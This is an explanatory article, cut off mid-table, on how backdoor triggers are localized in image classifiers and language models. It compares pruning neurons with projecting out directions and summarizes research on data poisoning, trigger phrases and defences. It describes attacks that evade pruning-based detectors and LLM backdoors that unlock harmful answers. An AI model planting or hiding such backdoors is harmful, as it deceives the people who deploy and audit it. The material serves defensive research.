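# Neurons or directions: how a backdoor trigger is localized inside a neural network

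## Backdoors, neurons and directions

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a prompt. On other inputs, the network behaves normally or almost normally. Backdoors matter because few people train the networks they use. They download a finished model or pay someone else to train one, then test it on data that almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger.

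Because ordinary testing is so likely to miss a backdoor, some researchers look inside the network for a trace of the trigger. One approach is to find a handful of neurons (individual units of the network) that respond to the trigger, and switch them off. Another is to find a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and subtract it. The two approaches can give opposite results on the same network, and understanding why requires a little linear algebra.

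### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They add altered examples to the training data, and the network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful buyer might have caught. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office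 and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an equally simple example for text. Khilar fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The user often suggests an answer in the question, and the clean training examples teach the model to answer correctly regardless. The poisoned examples begin with "Quartz ledger:" and teach it to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, unless the prompt begins with the trigger phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

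Poisoning takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger string. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Some developers now plant harmless backdoors so that others can study them. The language models in *Gaperon* (2025) switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the switch works 98.9% of the time for French and 98.3% for German.

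Two numbers describe a backdoored network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it handles correctly. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an ASR near 100% and leaves clean accuracy at about 88%, where it was before. Judging a defence also requires both numbers, because a defence can bring ASR to zero by ruining the network. ASRs from different papers may not be comparable, because the definition can vary with the attacker's goal. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses two definitions. If the attacker wants one specific output, ASR is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class. If the attacker only wants errors, ASR is one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. Souly and colleagues add a third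 measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It shows whether the backdoor responds specifically to its own trigger or to anything unusual in the prompt.

### Neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry:

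a = φ(W a_prev + b)

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting list a is the layer's activation vector. With n entries, it is a point in an n-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, slide the same small filter across the whole picture. In these networks, researchers usually treat all the outputs of one filter, called a channel, as a single neuron.

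A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space. The value of an activation a along v is the dot product v·a, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, which can include two of them or all of them.

An example with two neurons shows the difference between locating a trigger in neurons and locating it in a direction. Suppose that an input produces the activation (3, 1), and that the same input with the trigger added produces (6, 5). The first neuron rises by 3 and the second by 4, so both respond to the trigger. The change is the vector (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along v rises from 2.6 to 7.6, an increase equal to the full length of the change. Its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.8, so the trigger moves the activation only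 along v.

A neuron is itself a direction, since the first neuron in the example is (1, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat interpretable neurons as a special case of features that lie along directions. Whether this case deserves special attention depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it distinguishes the coordinate axes from all other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Such axes are called a privileged basis. Even with a privileged basis, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, a network can still represent a feature as a combination of neurons, which allows it to pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions (superposition). Doubts about single neurons are older than the research on backdoors. *Intriguing properties of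 neural networks* (2013) argued that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

The case for looking at single coordinates is even weaker in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token (a fragment of text or a patch of an image). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately, take turns reading the vector and adding their output to it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write one such round as h_new = h_old + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp, where each z is a layer's internal activation and each W is the matrix that writes it into the stream.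 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that because no ReLU acts on the stream itself, one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The coordinates are therefore arbitrary in principle, but not completely so in practice. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* discusses evidence that individual coordinates have some special significance, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

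### The trigger difference

To find a backdoor's trace at a given layer, researchers run the network on an input x with and without the trigger t and subtract:

d(x) = a(x with t) − a(x)

This is the trigger difference, (3, 4) in the example above. It varies from input to input, so researchers usually average it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, average over pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the same method on a backdoored classifier, then divides the average by its length to get a direction.

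In text the subtraction is less clean, because adding any phrase to a prompt changes the activations, whether or not the phrase is a trigger. To address this, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real Gaperon trigger with fake ones in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. For each target language, they wrote ten other Latin sequences that matched the real trigger in total length and in tokens per word. They then copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, layer by layer, and checked whether the output shifted towards the target language. They found that information about the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

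Other choices change what the difference measures. Kim and colleagues average activations over the tokens of the response, so their difference probably reflects the text the model is writing as well as the trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, study backdoors in adapters, which are small weight updates of the form BA that users add to a frozen model. They measure only the adapter's contribution to the difference, BA z(x with t) − BA z(x), where z is the activation entering the adapted part of the network. This leaves out what the frozen model itself does with the extra words.

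Averaging the trigger differences almost always yields a direction, even when the individual differences point in very different directions. Computing this average is therefore not evidence that the backdoor lies along it. Testing that requires changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the ASR changes. Measuring the differences also requires knowing the trigger, which a real defender usually does not. Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend their measurement as a defence, and Kim and colleagues assume that some other method has already found the trigger.

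### Pruning and projection

Pruning sets a neuron to zero on every input. In a convolutional layer this means deleting one output channel, which is how Liu and colleagues use the word. Projection removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction v and leaves everything perpendicular to v in place:

a′ = a − (v·a) v = (I − vvᵀ) a

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ is the matrix that picks out the component along v. Applied to the two-neuron layer, the operations give these results:

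| Edit | Without trigger | With trigger | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (6, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Prune neuron 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| Prune neuron 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Project out (0.6, 0.8) | (1.44, −1.08) | (1.44, −1.08) | (0, 0) |

Pruning one neuron leaves 4 of the trigger difference's 5 units of length, and pruning the other leaves 3. Whether the backdoor still works then depends on how later layers use what remains. Projection makes the two activations identical, so later layers that receive only this vector get no information about whether the trigger was present. But projection also moves the ordinary activation, from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08). A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so the next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training.

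Pruning is a kind of projection. If v is the axis of neuron i, a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, then I − vvᵀ is the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by zero. Multiplying by that matrix zeroes neuron i and leaves the others unchanged. Pruning k neurons projects out k axes. Fu and Gao write the general operation as I − αUUᵀ, where the columns of U are k perpendicular directions of length 1 and α sets how much of the component along each direction to remove. Setting α = 1 removes these components entirely, while a smaller α only shrinks them.

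A defender can also make the projection permanent by editing the network's weights. If a layer writes its output through a matrix W, replacing W with W − vvᵀW stops the layer from ever writing along v. In a transformer, many layers write to the same stream, so Karayalçin and colleagues edit the initial embedding and every attention and MLP output matrix. Across 33 backdoored image models, this cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

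If a defender prunes every suspicious neuron and the trigger still works, the defender may have picked the wrong neurons, or the backdoor may be spread across many neurons. A backdoor spread across many neurons can still lie along a single direction, because the neuron axes are only n of the infinitely many directions in the space. If we redraw the two-neuron example with v as the first axis, the trigger difference becomes (5, 0), which lies entirely along that axis, even though the network hasn't changed. This is why Karayalçin and colleagues call the search for backdoor neurons "less principled" in transformers, where features need not line up with the coordinates of the residual stream.

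The trigger might push different inputs in many different directions, in which case no choice of axes would gather the backdoor into a few coordinates. Pruning could fail for this reason, or because the defender looked for a concentrated backdoor in the wrong coordinates. A failed pruning attempt alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

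## Neuron-localized backdoors and the pruning test

Let F be a network and F₋S the same network after zeroing every neuron in a set S. A backdoor in F is neuron-localized if, for some small S, F₋S has an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and clean accuracy within a tolerance ε of F's.

The pruning test is a search for such a set. Trying every candidate is infeasible, since a layer of 512 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten. Defenders instead score each neuron and prune from the highest score down until the backdoor stops working or accuracy has fallen too far. The result depends on how they score the neurons, how many neurons they still count as a small group, and how much accuracy they are willing to lose, all of which the definition leaves open.

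Someone who knows the trigger can score neurons by their effect on the backdoor itself. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, define a backdoor loss L_bd(F), which is the average cross-entropy between the network's output on triggered images and the true labels of those images. It is high while the backdoor works. The sensitivity of neuron i is the amount by which pruning it lowers this loss:

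sensitivity(i) = L_bd(F) − L_bd(F₋{i})

Backdoor neurons are those with a sensitivity above some threshold. This score measures each neuron's effect directly, but only by removing one neuron at a time. If two neurons each carry enough of the trigger's signal to flip the output alone, removing either changes almost nothing, so both get a sensitivity near zero, even though removing both would stop the attack. Computing the score also requires the trigger, so a defender without it has to guess which neurons would score high.

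### Neurons that are silent on clean inputs

The earliest of these guesses came from an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered images activate neurons which clean images leave dormant. Liu and colleagues turned it into a defence in 2018. They ran the network on N clean images, scored each neuron by its average activation,

s_i = (1/N) Σ_j a_i(x_j)

and pruned the lowest scores first. The assumption is that a backdoor occupies capacity that the ordinary task doesn't need, so that removing it costs little.

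They tested the rule on three networks. The face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. The speech recognizer classified each spoken digit as the next one when a noise pattern was added. The traffic-sign detector had a Post-it note as its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate had then fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

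They pruned only the last convolutional layer, and the ASR did not collapse until between 68% and 82% of that layer's channels were gone. This large share reflects the pruning order more than the size of the backdoor. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them had no effect. The neurons that responded only to the trigger came next. Since the ASR fell sharply once pruning passed a certain point, the backdoor may have depended on a modest number of neurons that were pruned only after many useless ones.

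The same paper shows how an attacker can defeat the rule. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned ones as decoys, with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive. Clean and triggered inputs then activate the same neurons, about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. Pruning the speech network until its ASR falls to 13% now reduces clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. This backdoor uses few neurons, but it isn't neuron-localized, because the network also needs those neurons to process clean inputs.

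Liu and colleagues therefore recommend retraining the pruned network briefly on clean data, a combination they call fine-pruning. This defends better than pruning alone but is less useful for locating a backdoor, because retraining can change weights anywhere in the network. On the face recognizer with decoy neurons, retraining without any pruning reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 0%. So when a backdoor disappears after both steps, the pruned neurons may not have been involved in it.

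### Neurons that change most under the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence by Wang and colleagues, begins by reconstructing the trigger. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, describe the procedure. For every class, the defender searches for the smallest change to an image that would send all inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a version of the trigger. The defender then compares each neuron's mean activation on clean inputs, z̄_c, with its mean on inputs carrying the recovered trigger, z̄_b, and prunes in decreasing order of

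|z̄_c − z̄_b|

If both averages are computed over the same images, a neuron's score is the absolute value of its coordinate in the average trigger difference. In the two-neuron example with a trigger difference of (3, 4), the second neuron has the higher score and would be pruned first.

The rule is reliable only if the neurons that change most also matter most. But a tiny change in a neuron's activation can still flip the output if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight. Tan and Shokri exploited this by retraining a network so that the activations of its backdoor neurons shrank towards a hundred-thousandth of their former size, while the backdoor still worked. The defence then pruned useful neurons first, and the ASR rose during pruning.

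The results from before they attacked the defence are more informative for the definition. They had trained four ordinary backdoored networks, using DenseNet and VGG on both CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger was a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images. They even gave the defence the true trigger instead of a reconstruction. Pruning removed the backdoor from DenseNet on traffic signs but lowered accuracy by about 8%, so a defender willing to lose only 4% would have stopped before the backdoor was gone. Pruning also worked on VGG with CIFAR-10. On the other two networks, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor went away, even though neither network had been designed to resist pruning.

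### Neurons that are easy to disturb

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang published in 2021, doesn't need a trigger. It rests on the idea that a backdoored network contains a shortcut to the attacker's target class, and that a small push on the neurons along the shortcut will send even clean images there. To find them, the defender multiplies each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, and searches for the small changes that do the most damage on clean data:

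max L_clean((1 + δ) w, (1 + ξ) b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

Here ε is the largest relative change allowed. The defender also gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and trains the masks to keep the clean loss low both with and without this disturbance. The defender then prunes the neurons whose masks end up near zero, because the network is safer without them.

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the method did well on many attacks but failed on an "all-to-all" backdoor, in which the trigger shifts every class to the next one. The ASR fell only from 93.9% to 86.2%, and clean accuracy dropped by more than 4 points. One possible reason is that an all-to-all backdoor has no single target class that a disturbed network could collapse into predicting.

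### Neurons with two populations of activations

Zheng and colleagues' own rules use the values that neurons compute before the nonlinearity. Across many clean images, those values form roughly a bell curve. In a neuron that responds to the trigger, a poisoned dataset produces two overlapping bell curves, one for clean images and one for triggered images:

(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where ρ is the share of poisoned images, and N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

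A defender who holds the poisoned training data can look for this shape. Among all distributions with a given variance, a single bell curve has the highest differential entropy, −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz. The defender rescales every neuron's values to the same variance, then prunes the neurons with unusually low entropy.

A defender who has only the network and some clean images can use its batch-normalization layers, which store the mean μ̃ and variance σ̃² of each neuron's values during training. If the training data was poisoned, the stored numbers describe the mixture, and for a backdoor neuron they won't match the mean μ and variance σ² that the defender measures on clean images. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves:

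D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

On CIFAR-10, the defender prunes any neuron whose score is more than three standard deviations from its layer's average in the suspicious direction. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of a layer's neurons can score that far out, so when pruning succeeds, it has removed only a small group.

Both rules assume that the trigger shifts the mean a lot in the backdoor neurons and hardly at all in the rest, and Zheng and colleagues write that their methods work only when this holds. With 10% of images poisoned, the formula gives a score of about 0.18 for a neuron that the trigger shifts by four standard deviations. If a shift of the same total length were spread evenly over 400 neurons, each would move by only 0.2 standard deviations and score about 0.0002, so none would stand out from its neighbours.

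However, the assumption held up well on ordinary attacks. The table gives the ASR, in percent, that Zheng and colleagues measured for seven ways of planting a backdoor in an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Entropy rule | Batch-norm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 100.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
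| Patch, all-to-all | 93.9 | 66.8 | 86.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label | 98.8 | 99.4 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Image warping | 99.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Blended image | 99.6 | 90.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Reflection | 98.4 | 76.0 | 27.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Trigger varies with input | 97.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Clean accuracy under the last two rules never fell by more than a point. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the entropy rule has the advantage of using the poisoned training set, while the others use 500 clean images. But on three of the attacks, the batch-norm rule worked with as few as ten clean images.

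The entropy rule removes the all-to-all backdoor almost completely by pruning a few outlying neurons, so the backdoor did depend on a small set. Adversarial Neuron Pruning missed that set, and its result alone would make the backdoor look spread out. Even the better rules did not fully remove every backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the reflection attack kept an ASR of 17% under the entropy rule and 24% under the batch-norm rule.

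### Pruning in language models

Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers, which assign labels from a fixed list. A language model writes open-ended text, and a backdoor may change its behaviour more generally, for example by making it answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a pruning method called DeCNIP on backdoors of this sort.

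DeCNIP first searches for a three-token string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The strings usually look like debris. For a Llama model whose real trigger was "BadMagic", one of them was "Hawth grpc!", and it worked slightly better than the original, with an ASR of 86% against 83%. The defender then averages each neuron's activation over harmful requests with the string (A_trig) and over a mixture of harmful and harmless requests without it (A_normal). A neuron counts as critical if both averages are positive and

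A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

One model uses η = 1 and λ = 0.25. With these settings, a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one whose average rises from 10 to 12 doesn't, because the relative increase is only 20%. In some of the weight matrices, a neuron also qualifies if its average changes sign by more than η. A neuron never qualifies if the trigger reduces its activity without reversing its sign, even though a backdoor could work by suppressing activity.

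DeCNIP reduced the mean ASR on the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models and four attacks. It altered about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept around 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. Three other pruning methods left mean ASRs of about 30%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, DeCNIP reduced the ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

This looks like the best evidence so far for neuron-localized backdoors in language models, but it doesn't quite meet the definition. DeCNIP multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor rather than setting them to zero (Li and colleagues give the factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another). As the factor approaches zero, the ASR stays low but the model's general abilities collapse. Those neurons evidently support general abilities too, so a strict pruning test would fail on accuracy.

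It is also unclear how much the critical neurons have to do with the trigger. Similar searches find strings that get past the safety training of models with no backdoor, so some of these neurons may belong to a general mechanism for complying with harmful requests. Damping that mechanism would stop the trigger from working without removing the model's ability to recognize it. Some of these backdoors were also easy to remove by other means, since ordinary safety fine-tuning brought the mean ASR down to between 1% and 3% on three of the five models.

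### Triggers that share neurons with clean inputs

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained eight face recognizers with triggers that alter the face itself. Four were photo-app filters, such as one that makes a person look old, that changed 78% to 88% of the image. The other four were natural expressions, such as a smile or raised eyebrows. Triggers like these might be expected to use more neurons than a small patch does. In all eight networks, several neurons in the second-to-last layer responded strongly to the trigger.

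This is a problem for methods that look for a single compromised neuron. We can conclude less from it about pruning, which can remove several neurons at once. A backdoor that uses five or ten neurons would still be neuron-localized. Sarkar and colleagues didn't prune these neurons, and they couldn't run ABS, the main single-neuron detector of the time, because its developers had released a version for only one dataset.

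In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) ran a pruning test, which failed. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses over time, using recordings from event cameras, which register each change in brightness at each pixel. The trigger alters only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing a whole recording into a short burst. The attack is clean-label, meaning that the attacker modifies examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In its strongest configurations, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100%.

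For the pruning test, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by firing rate on clean recordings, removed the least active first, and stopped when accuracy had dropped by 4 points. The attack success rate didn't change in three of the six networks. In the others it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop had a standard error of 0.27, so even that may be noise.

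Riaño and colleagues' explanation is that a clean-label attacker never edits the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean inputs, and no dormant backdoor neuron forms. This could be what happened. The decoy attack on Liu and colleagues' dormancy rule shows that networks can store a backdoor in shared neurons, and the language models that broke when DeCNIP turned neurons off entirely also suggest this.

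But the argument doesn't establish this. Attackers who change labels usually don't modify the weights either. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor through the training data alone, and dormant neurons still formed. Clean labels also don't rule out a small, removable set of neurons. In the clean-label row of the table above, fine-pruning, which begins with the same dormancy ranking, left the ASR at 99.4%. The entropy rule reduced the same attack's ASR to 0.9% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. That was a different kind of network with a different trigger, so the result may not carry over. Still, it shows that a neuron-localized backdoor can survive dormancy-based pruning.

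Riaño and colleagues could have checked their explanation by measuring how much removing each neuron hurts the backdoor and how much it hurts clean accuracy. If the same neurons matter most for both, the two tasks share neurons. But they report only the outcome of pruning, which would look the same if the important neurons had been ranked too low. They also tested only one layer.

### What a failed pruning test leaves open

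A trigger and the ordinary task may share every neuron but use them in different combinations. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are active with or without the trigger, so pruning either one damages the ordinary signal. Yet the trigger moves the activation along a single line.

There are signs of this in networks where pruning failed. Tan and Shokri also tried spectral signatures, a method that takes all the training images with a given label, finds the direction along which their activations vary most, and discards the images furthest out along it. For the two networks that pruning couldn't repair, this left only 37 of 2,241 poisoned images in one training set and 11 of 1,844 in the other. Networks retrained on the remaining images had ASRs of 1.1% and 0.3%. In one of the networks where pruning had no effect, Riaño and colleagues found that a score along one direction in the pruned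 layer picked out all the poisoned recordings of the two effective triggers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones may not cause the misbehaviour, and sometimes the separation is weak. In the face recognizers, the same method clearly separated the examples for only one of the eight triggers, the slightly open mouth. So a direction may also fail where pruning does. A failed pruning test shows only that one ranking, applied to certain layers with a certain limit on accuracy loss, identified no small set of coordinates that the network could do without.

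## Backdoors that lie along one direction

A backdoor is direction-localized at a given layer if a single unit vector r in that layer's activation space passes three tests:

- Separation: triggered inputs have a larger component r·a than clean inputs, so one threshold tells the two groups apart.
- Addition: adding a multiple of r to the activations of clean inputs makes the network do what the attacker chose.
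- Removal: projecting r out of the activations ends the attack and costs little clean accuracy.

The separation test only compares activations, and almost any network that can detect the trigger will pass it. Even a traffic-sign classifier with no backdoor, trained on unaltered photographs, probably has some direction along which a yellow square raises the activation, since a sign with a square looks different from one without. The addition and removal tests are causal, because they hold the input fixed, change the activation along r, and check whether the output changes. A network passes them only if its later layers use the component along r. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly distinguishes features in language models that respond to a trigger from features that cause the behaviour.

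Adding r shows that it is sufficient for the attack, and removing it shows that it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a network carries two copies of the trigger's signal along perpendicular directions, and either copy is enough to produce the attack. Removing only one then doesn't stop it.

Both causal tests, adding a direction and removing it, can also mislead. Late in a classifier, some direction represents the answer "speed limit", and adding enough of it will change the answer in any network, backdoored or not. Removing a direction could stop an attack just by damaging the network. One control for this is to project out a random direction and compare the results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies language models but not backdoors, did this for an unwanted behaviour it calls derailing. Projecting out the fitted direction reduced derailing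 from 21 of 50 responses to 9 on one half of the test items, and from 23 to 5 on the other half. With a random direction, the counts were 19 and 23.

### Finding the vector

The simplest choice of r is the average trigger difference, scaled to length 1. When there are no matched pairs of inputs, *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean activation of a set of clean images from that of a separate set of triggered ones. This agrees on average with the paired estimate if both sets contain the same mix of images. Otherwise, the vector also includes other differences between the sets. For example, if stop signs were more common among the triggered images, it would partly be a stop-sign direction.

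A defender who has the poisoned training data can look for a direction without knowing the trigger or which examples contain it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced spectral signatures, the method that Tan and Shokri later used on networks that pruning couldn't repair. Its direction v is the top right singular vector of a matrix whose rows are the activations a_i of one label's examples minus their mean ā. The examples to delete before retraining are those with the highest scores

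τ_i = ((a_i − ā)·v)²

To see why v should point towards the poisoned examples, suppose that they make up a share ε of a label's examples, and that Δ is the difference between their mean activation and that of the clean examples. The covariance of the whole group is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, this term is large enough that v has a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with Δ. When 5% of a label's examples are poisoned, the condition on ‖Δ‖² holds if the two means are at least about 11σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

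In a CIFAR-10 experiment, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In most of the runs that Tran and colleagues list, deletion left fewer than ten poisoned images. In one of the worst, it left 57 of 250, but the retrained network's attack success rate was only 2.0%, against 1.2% for a network that had never seen the trigger. The method didn't work on raw pixels, so the network's training must have amplified the trigger's signal. Researchers still use versions of the method's score, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) for models trained on source code, and in *SCRUB-FL* (2026) for federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data.

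But v shows only that the two groups are separated. Part of Δ may also reflect the difference between planes and birds rather than the trigger, because the comparison is between planes with a trigger and birds without one.

The third way to get a vector is to train a linear probe. The defender fits weights w and a threshold b so that w·a exceeds b on triggered inputs and falls below it on clean ones, then takes r = w/‖w‖. Fitting w to separate the groups as cleanly as possible gives noisy neurons little weight. If activations in both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the best w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, not to Δ.

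In the two-neuron example, the trigger difference is (3, 4). Suppose the neurons vary independently, with variances of 1 and 16. The probe's best w is then proportional to (3, 0.25), which lies nearly along the first neuron's axis. The two groups' means are 3.2 standard deviations apart along w, compared with 1.5 along the trigger difference. But projecting out w leaves 3.7 of the trigger difference's 5 units of length. The trigger difference is a worse detector here but a better direction to add or remove, because it is the change that the trigger makes.

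### Blocking every write along the vector

In a transformer, projecting r out at one layer may not be enough. Later layers can recognize the trigger from whatever remains and write along r again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* avoids this by projecting at all 80 layers of its model. Weight orthogonalization achieves much the same thing permanently, by replacing each output matrix W with

W_new = W − rrᵀW

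This applies the projection I − rrᵀ to everything the layer writes. If z is the layer's internal activation, the component of its new output along r is

rᵀW_new z = rᵀWz − (rᵀr)(rᵀWz) = 0

because r has length 1 and so rᵀr = 1. No input can make the edited layer write along r. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that the attention and MLP layers have written so far:

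h_L = h_0 + W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_L z_L

If the defender edits the embedding matrix and every output matrix, neither these terms nor their sum has a component along r. Biases and other constant terms may still add a component along r, but it is the same whether or not the trigger is present. The component along r therefore gives later layers no information about the trigger.

If the edit stops the attack, the network probably relied on r. If the attack still works, r may have come from the wrong layer, because the edit uses the same vector in every layer and the network may represent the trigger along different vectors in different layers. Kim and colleagues apply the same kind of edit to language models and add a correction to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

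### Removing one direction from vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues ran the broadest test of this edit. They used backdoored image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and trained models. Each classifier was a ViT-B/16, a 12-block transformer whose tokens represent image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others through attention, and the network computes its classification from this token alone.

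The experiments used seven attacks. BadNet and TrojanNN place a fixed pattern on part of the image, and Blended mixes a picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly, and BPP reduces its colour precision. SSBA and InputAware generate a different trigger for each image. All seven attacks were used on CIFAR-100, all but InputAware on CIFAR-10, and only TrojanNN, WaNet and SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet. Each combination of attack and dataset was run at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, giving 48 models. The averages below cover the 33 models in which the backdoor had an ASR of at least 90%.

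For each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues computed two average trigger differences, one from the class token and one from all the tokens joined end to end. In the second, each position in the image had its own part of the vector. They steered the network by adding a difference vector to the activations of clean images at one layer, or subtracting it from the activations of triggered images. For the summary results, they used the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer. The table gives all results in percent, except the number of models.

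| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| ASR before any change | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Clean images sent to the target class by adding the vector, class token only | 59.3 | 62.1 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| The same, all tokens | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Triggered images returned to their true class by subtracting the vector, class token only | 22.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
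| The same, all tokens | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| ASR after weight orthogonalization | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Triggered images classified correctly after weight orthogonalization | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Clean accuracy before weight orthogonalization | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
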